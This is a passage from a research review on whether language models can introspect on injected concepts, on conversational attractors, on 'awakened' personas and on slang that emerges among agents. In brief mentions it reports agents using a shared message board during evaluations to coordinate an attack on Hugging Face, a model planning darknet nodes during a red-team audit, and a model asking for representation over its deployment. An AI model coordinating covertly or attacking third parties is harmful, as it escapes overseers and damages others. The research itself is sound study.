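The experiment directly supports the first three, at least in the successful trials. Lindsey argues for the fourth but did not show it directly. A bread vector should push a model towards talking about bread, but that doesn't explain why the model would answer yes when asked whether it detects an injected thought. Answering yes seems to need an extra step in which the model detects that something is out of place.

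He tested two of the simpler explanations. The vectors might make the model more likely to say "yes" in general, but they did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions. The model might also say yes because that answer lets it talk about bread. In a second version of the prompt, a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept, and Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had injected the "bread" vector before the forced answer, the model more often claimed the word was intentional and invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector afterwards had no such effect, so the model seems to check its earlier activations. The injection worked best just past the middle of the network, at a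 different layer than in the experiment that asked about injected thoughts, which suggests several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to introspect.

### Noticing without knowing what

The control for a bias towards "yes" is important because some models fail it. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) measured how much injections raised the logit of "Yes" relative to "No" in Llama-3.1-8B, both for the introspection question and for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the results for the two kinds of question were almost identical (correlation 0.999). A "yes" from that model is therefore no evidence of introspection, though the problem may not arise in larger models.

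*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports a subtler bias in Qwen3-235B. At many layers, an injection made the model as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a setting where these two rates differed, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time, and 16% of its coherent replies agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about its own injected thought than when asked any of these other questions, so it does detect some injections, but its raw rate of yes answers overstates how often.

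The researchers also tested whether models can identify the concept they detect. Across 821 concepts, excluding incoherent replies, Qwen reported a detection in up to 54% of trials at its best layer but named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If the model had partial information about the concept, one would expect near misses, such as "river" for "ocean".

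Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model notices that something is unusual without knowing what, and that continued steering eventually produces the right word. Two further results support this. When the injection stopped before the reply began, detection barely changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into a reply, while right ones took between 15 and 43 words, depending on the layer. If they are right, ordinary steering explains the naming in Lindsey's successful trials, and only the noticing needs a special explanation. Lindsey also considers the noticing more interesting than the naming.

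### Signals that the answers miss

A model can also detect an injected concept without its sampled answers showing it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange of a conversation, and removed it before asking the model about it. The only trace left was in the intermediate results that the model stores for earlier tokens. With no explanatory text in the prompt, the probability that it would answer "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one.

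That difference would not be noticeable from reading the answers, so the researchers also used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. A clear "yes" signal appeared late in the network, peaked around layers 58 to 62 of 64, and then mostly disappeared. Lederman and Mahowald saw similar suppression in their two models.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also had the model choose the injected concept from a list of nine. Under the best prompt, its internal predictions carried 1.66 bits of information about the right answer, out of a maximum of $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$. This seems to contradict the claim that models detect an injection without identifying its content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the information may survive without the model recognising it. A vector for "death" could make the option "death" more likely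 even if the model has noticed nothing, and the list test can't distinguish this from recognition.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found an even wider gap between activations and answers. He altered the internal computations of eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and asked each whether anything had changed. The reports had an AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen altered run scores higher than an unaltered one) of 0.5007, where guessing would give 0.5. Yet a simple classifier trained on the activations detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another.

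A classifier can unsurprisingly detect a change that a researcher made to the activations, but this doesn't show that the model used the change. Ferrara's fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B is more informative. After a little training on such reports, it correctly sorted all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs, even though the alterations used directions it had not seen before. Small models can evidently learn to make these reports, even if they don't do so by default.

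### How detection works

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used 500 concepts to trace how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. "Gate" features in later layers promote the answer "No" by default. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of "evidence carrier" features each respond to particular kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates. If the gates become weak enough, the model reports an injection. Resetting the most important gates to their normal values cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying those gates' values from injected runs into normal runs produced up to 25.1% false detections, so the gates are a large part of the cause but not all of it. Naming the concept relied mostly on other, later parts of the network, which supports Lederman and Mahowald.

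The ability can also be traced fairly clearly to one stage of training. Macar and colleagues tested successive checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B. Neither the pretrained model nor the one after supervised fine-tuning could tell injected trials from controls. Detection with almost no false alarms first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Any one subject in the preference data was enough to produce some of the effect, and no single subject was necessary. The ability therefore looks like an unintended by-product, which fits the first of Rogers and Luccioni's definitions of emergence. Evidence that the ability emerges with scale is weaker. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in Lindsey's tests, but performance did not strongly follow capability among the other Claude models.

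Smaller models can do well when asked where a concept was injected. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten labelled tokens. They injected a concept at one token or at none, and the model had to answer with that token's label or "none". Average accuracy on injected trials was 44% to 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. This is better evidence than a yes-or-no answer, because a general bias towards "yes" wouldn't help a model choose the right position. But the researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, and the Llama model named a position in 37% of trials with no injection.

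Zou and colleagues found one group of attention heads that affects whether the model reports a position and another that affects which position it reports. When they combined the first group's output from an injection at one token with the second group's output from an injection at a second token, the model usually reported the second token's position. Macar's team had found that attention hardly mattered for detection, but the difference is probably due to the tasks. In Zou's task, the change is at an earlier token and attention has to carry it to the answer, whereas in Lindsey's set-up the injection is still active when the model replies.

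### Telling an injection from a prompt

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's activations are altered on exactly the trials where something is odd, so a correct report could come from detecting either. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separates the two by adding a condition in which the researchers tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept but leave its activations alone. A model that specifically detects injections should not report one in this condition.

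When the only choices were an injection or nothing, Gemma-3-27B called 48.5% of these text trials injections, but only 10.9% of the real ones. That choice is a little unfair, because the model had no way to report a manipulation of the text. Singh and colleagues therefore also offered a third option. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
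|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Added text about an obsession | 55% | 17% | 28% |

The model usually detected an injection, but misclassified it as a prompt manipulation about as often as it classified it correctly. None of the models tested could reliably distinguish injections from prompt manipulations. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original experiment may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

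This seems a fair reading for these models, but the table also shows a problem with the test. Llama could see the text about an obsession and still answered "nothing" more than half the time, so it may have had trouble with the task itself. It also did best with injections at layer 2 of 80, so close to the input that the two manipulations may be hard to distinguish. As a different control, Zou and colleagues put the concept words in the text instead of injecting them. The models then did badly at picking out the position, so an odd word alone doesn't explain their success with injections. But Zou and colleagues did not ask the models to tell a word from an injection.

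*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi et al., 2026) also tests this confusion, using images. It gave six models a picture, injected an unrelated concept, and asked what they saw and what thought they detected. With a plain grey image, Gemma-3-27B detected and named about a third of the injected concepts. When the prompt only asked for the first word that came to mind, the same injections produced the right word 3% of the time. None of the other models clearly beat that baseline. Gemma also reported the concept as visible in the grey image in 23% of trials. When the picture showed a real object, it detected and named the concept only 3% of the time.

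Part of the disagreement is about what "introspection" means. Zou and colleagues accept anomaly detection as introspection if the report depends on the internal state and isn't a direct translation of it. Singh and colleagues require the model to represent the state as a state. They point out that a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grew too large could detect injections reliably. The models are more selective than such a rule, since random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors produced no reports in Gemma-3-27B. But a model can be sensitive to some directions and not others without representing its own thoughts.

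### When a prompt raises the detection rate

All these rates depend heavily on the prompt. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues deleted one sentence telling Gemma that an injected thought is separate from the image, its success rate fell from 35% to 10%. When they asked about the injection before the image, it fell to zero. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 prompts, and accuracy ranged from 50% (chance) to 84%. The best prompt combined a vague question with meaningless text. Another prompt, which included a document on how a model might access its earlier states, raised the probability of "yes" after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%, but raised the false alarm rate only from 0.2% to 0.8%.

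One might suspect that the document simply talked the model into saying yes. The control trials rule this out, because they contain the same document, and a prompt that is identical in both conditions can't tell the model which one it is in. Accuracy here is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of trial:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{injection}) + 1 - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no injection})\Big]$$

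With the document, accuracy is about 70%. If the document had raised the probability of saying yes to 40% on both injected and control trials, accuracy would have stayed at 50%. A prompt that widens the gap between injected and control trials is therefore evidence that the weights contain an ability, which the prompt elicits. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. Since that is below chance, the injection must still have affected the model's answers, but it made the model say yes less often than on control trials.

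Changes to the network can also widen the gap between detections and false alarms. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction involved in refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that training models to deny having thoughts also suppresses true reports. Adding a single trained vector to the network raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points with no false alarms.

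This sensitivity to the prompt is also a reason not to trust any single report. The 84% comes from the best of 24 prompts, and someone who asks a model about itself can't know whether their prompt is one that works well. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% with one, but only 2 of the 50 replies to injections suggested it had recognised the concept. The ability seems to work much better when the prompt explains what to look for, but such a prompt may also supply the vocabulary for the rest of the answer. Opus 4.1 often added that an injected thought felt intrusive or unnatural, and the experiment can't confirm those details.

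Injection is also an artificial disturbance that models don't encounter in training, so a model that can detect it may still be unable to detect its ordinary internal states. If a model tells a user that it has a hidden persona, there is no control trial for comparison, and nobody knows which internal state the report should match.

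## Open-ended conversations and groups of agents

Claims about hidden personas mostly come from long conversations, where prompt effects are hard to rule out. The context includes the model's own earlier replies, so the model in effect prompts itself, and a small early cue can grow into a strong pattern.

### How a small cue can grow

Suppose that a theme takes up a share $s_0$ of the first message, and that each turn multiplies its odds by $g$. After $t$ turns, its share $s_t$ is given by

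$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = g^{\,t}\,\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}$$

If the theme starts at 1% and $g$ is 1.4, it takes up about 10% of the text after 7 turns, 89% after 20 and more than 99% after 30. If $g$ is 0.9, the theme fades. Real conversations are much less regular, but the formula separates the effect of the prompt, which supplies the first cue, from that of the weights, which largely determine whether the model builds on it.

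With $g$ at 1.4, a cue a tenth as strong would delay all this by only about seven turns. So if a model amplifies one theme far more than any other, its conversations will end up on that theme from almost any start, an end state researchers call an attractor. If the model amplifies many themes about equally, the one that gets ahead first tends to dominate, and each conversation ends somewhere different. Telling these two cases apart takes more than one transcript.

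### Conversations between two Claudes

Anthropic described the best-known attractor in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or messages of blank space. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this, and named the pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

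The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 of the 30-turn conversations that Anthropic analysed, an average of about 96 times in each. Feedback can go much further in one run than in others. Spiral emoji averaged 15 per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 in total, and most contained none.

When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other warmly, but had not reached the spiritual stage. This is consistent with a gradual build-up, although the option to leave also changed the situation.

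The opening prompts may have helped to set the topic. Two AI systems with no task have little in their context except the fact that they are AI systems, and in one published example the first message proposed comparing their experiences as AI models. Anthropic's automated safety tests are better evidence of what the weights contribute, because they gave the model a specific task or role. The model still reached the spiritual state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one of these, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and the model went from planning darknet nodes to writing verse about a gateless gate.

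Comparisons between models clarify the role of the weights. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a digest of later tests, covers 200 conversations for each of seven Claude models, with varied wordings of the opening instruction. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%). For Opus 4.6 it was performativity (46%), and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (50%). The figure for Opus 4 is far below 90–100%, probably because a conversation can touch on consciousness without it being the main topic.

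The models had the same set-up, so the differences between them must come mainly from their weights. These differences also show that not every language model drifts towards the topic of consciousness when it talks to itself. Jake Eaton, who interviewed the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, described the drift as "some sort of feedback loop". Two copies of one model would strengthen such a loop, since both tend to build on the same themes and neither is likely to change the subject.

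### Personas that seem to awaken

Some users report that a distinct persona has awakened in a chatbot during a long conversation, often with its own name and a wish for recognition. Replies on the forum LessWrong have mostly attributed this to the context. The user hints that someone may be there, the model responds as if that were true, and each answer reinforces the persona in the next. Other writers on the forum have pointed out that different users report similar personas, which one user's hopes can't explain. The similarity could come from shared training or from users copying each other's prompts.

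Interviews with Claude Opus 4 show that a little prompting can produce such a story. According to Anthropic, the research organisation Eleos found that simple differences in prompting could make the model claim that it had been hiding the truth ("I am a person") or dismiss the idea ("We're sophisticated pattern-matching systems, not conscious beings"). By default it said it was uncertain. When Eleos asked whether it consented to deployment and mentioned AI welfare, the model asked for welfare testing and independent representation. When Eleos worded the question more generically, it asked for things like transparency towards users.

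The reports are also a selected sample, and a popular chatbot could produce many striking transcripts even if the behaviour is rare. Anthropic screened 250,000 early conversations between Claude Opus 4 and real users and found signs of extreme happiness in 1,787. Of these, 3.87%, or about 70, involved recursive exploration of consciousness. That is about 1 in 3,600 of all the conversations screened, and a million conversations at the same rate would include nearly 300. This is only a rough guide to the number of striking transcripts, because these were joyful discussions of consciousness and not necessarily awakened personas.

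### Shared slang in Emergence World

Groups of agents have a similar feedback loop, except that each agent's messages enter the others' contexts. Staff at the New York company Emergence AI built a simulation of this kind, which several news reports covered, including Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests of agents end too soon to reveal how the agents' behaviour drifts during weeks of use.

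SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) describes the run, which put 80 agents into eight worlds for 16 days. Seven worlds used a single model each, and the eighth mixed them. The agents had jobs, money and reputations. Nobody told them to invent expressions, but "the ledger remembers" came to mean that past actions would count against you, and it appeared more than 5,000 times. In the mixed world, "cold read" appeared 1,472 times and meant a check by someone with no stake in the result. In the first days, human reviewers couldn't follow about 55% of messages from Gemini agents, 50% from OpenAI agents and 20% from DeepSeek agents, while Qwen and Mistral agents remained mostly understandable.

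The slang was usually compressed English. One Claude agent wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", meaning that the document had survived three independent reviews. SmarterArticles also points out that agents with trust scores have good reason to develop a vocabulary for trust. The agents read the rules of their world, so the subject of the slang is at least partly a prompt effect.

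The counts also overstate the evidence, because the 5,000 uses are not independent. Each use puts the phrase into other agents' contexts and makes the next use more likely. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a blog post about the platform, lists three lasting stores for each agent: a record of events, a diary of its own summaries, and notes on its relationships. This memory prolongs the effect, since a phrase in a diary can come back days later. The number of agents that adopted a phrase, and how soon they did, would be more informative than the total.

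*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) gives a physicist's perspective on the slang, based on two decades of research on conventions. In the standard Naming Game, two simulated agents meet at random and one proposes a name for an object. If the listener knows the name, both agents forget all alternatives; otherwise, the listener adds it to its list. The population eventually settles on one name, though no agent can see the whole group. In a 2015 experiment, Centola and Baronchelli paired people to name a face and rewarded them when their names matched. One name took over in well-mixed groups, while local conventions could persist when people met only certain partners.

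Language-model agents also formed conventions in a similar experiment in 2025, and some groups developed a bias that their members did not have individually. Later work found that changing the size of a group could amplify, create or reverse a bias. So testing one agent alone may not reveal how a group will behave, even when every agent has the same weights.

Agents in the Naming Game reach a shared vocabulary without a neural network, so a shared vocabulary is weak evidence of anything special about language models. Baronchelli is not surprised that some conventions arise, but says the particular terms may be unpredictable. He adds that the simulations have not shown an entirely new language, deliberate concealment or the sharp transition in his 2006 model. He also notes that each world ran only once. If "name-first" caught on among Claude agents and "clean null" among OpenAI agents, the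 cause could be the models or an accident of who said what first.

Emergence AI sells agent infrastructure to businesses and advertises "verified, governed" agents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents need better oversight. Readers therefore have reason to want the full transcripts, which the company had announced but not released by late September 2026. Conventions have also appeared outside its simulations. Baronchelli describes how METR and Redwood Research investigated agents that had discovered a shared message board during OpenAI evaluations. Words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" began to affect what the agents did. These conventions helped the agents organise an attack on the AI company Hugging Face but did not cause it.

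### Measuring structure in a group

Counting phrases doesn't establish whether a group is more than a collection of individuals. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a stricter criterion: a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about the outcome that none of them carries alone. They call this synergy. For two parts $X_1$ and $X_2$ and an outcome $Y$, the total information divides into

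$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Here Red is the information that both parts carry, $\text{Un}_1$ and $\text{Un}_2$ are the information that only the first or only the second carries, and Syn is the synergy. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and $Y$ is whether the coins match. Seeing one coin gives you no information about $Y$, but seeing both determines it, so all the information is synergy. A simple electronic gate can make the same comparison, so synergy is better treated as a minimum requirement than as proof of anything sophisticated.

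In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied the idea to a guessing game. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each chose a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents did not know one another's guesses or the size of the group, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond by adding 5, the total rises by 50 and may overshoot, so the group does better if its members respond differently from one another.

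Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had a persona, and 200 in which agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of the tests was

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

where $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$'s guess was from an equal share of the target. $S$ is positive if the group's error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do. Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. One kind of shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess, and another shifted agents' guesses in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others.

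After bias correction, $S$ was above zero in all three conditions, with the weakest evidence under the instruction to consider others ($p = 0.02$). The measure is much better at detecting a tendency across many groups than at classifying a single group. The combined result was highly significant, but only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce.

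The prompts made a larger difference to how the groups were organised. Personas made agents more consistently different from one another, and the instruction to consider others increased this further. The guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only when the agents were given that instruction. But the third agent's guesses added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair, so the stability came more from agents aligning with a common signal than from complex teamwork.

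All 600 groups used the same model, so the differences between conditions are prompt effects. The behaviour can still be emergent under Riedl and Rosas's criterion, which concerns how the parts combine, whatever the cause. The weights also matter, since the small Llama 8B mostly failed to stop its guesses from swinging back and forth, while Llama 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave broadly similar results to GPT-4.1.

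It is less clear that the structure helped. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts, and neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, though the combination did ($p = 0.014$). Riedl also used only one task and calculated synergy mainly for pairs, which misses patterns that need three or more agents. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that redundancy has several definitions, none universally best, and the amount of synergy depends on which one is used.

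### Restarts, new partners and other models

The most useful step for conversations and simulated worlds is to rerun them from different starting texts. If new Mistral worlds keep producing "the ledger remembers", the weights probably favour that phrase in such a setting. If each world produces a different slogan, the only repeatable finding is that groups form conventions. Removing the reputation system from some worlds would test how much of the vocabulary comes from the rules.

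Researchers can also change Claude's conversation partner. If Claude still drifts towards spiritual themes when it talks to another company's model, or to a script that keeps returning to practical matters, the drift does not depend on a second Claude. In group experiments, researchers could swap agents between worlds or add newcomers with empty memories, and record who adopts whose slang. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, an open platform for repeatable experiments of this kind. In one scenario, a doctor must guide a stranger through treating an alien before its condition worsens, so the agents have a reason to shorten their messages. The project also studies how the languages that agents develop pass to new agents. Running the same scenarios with several models would show which habits are specific to one of them.

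The obvious test for an awakened persona is to clear the context. A new chat may not be enough, because some services save notes about the user and add them to later conversations. The tester also has to turn those notes off and avoid prompts that describe the persona. If the persona doesn't appear in 20 fresh chats, the original conversation becomes a much better explanation than a stable character, though the persona's true rate under those conditions could still be as high as about 14%.

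If the persona returns without a cue and with the same name and manner, that suggests it comes from the model's weights. Training can make almost any answer recur, as with Qwen's repeated guess of "apple" in the injection tests, so the persona's return isn't evidence of a self.
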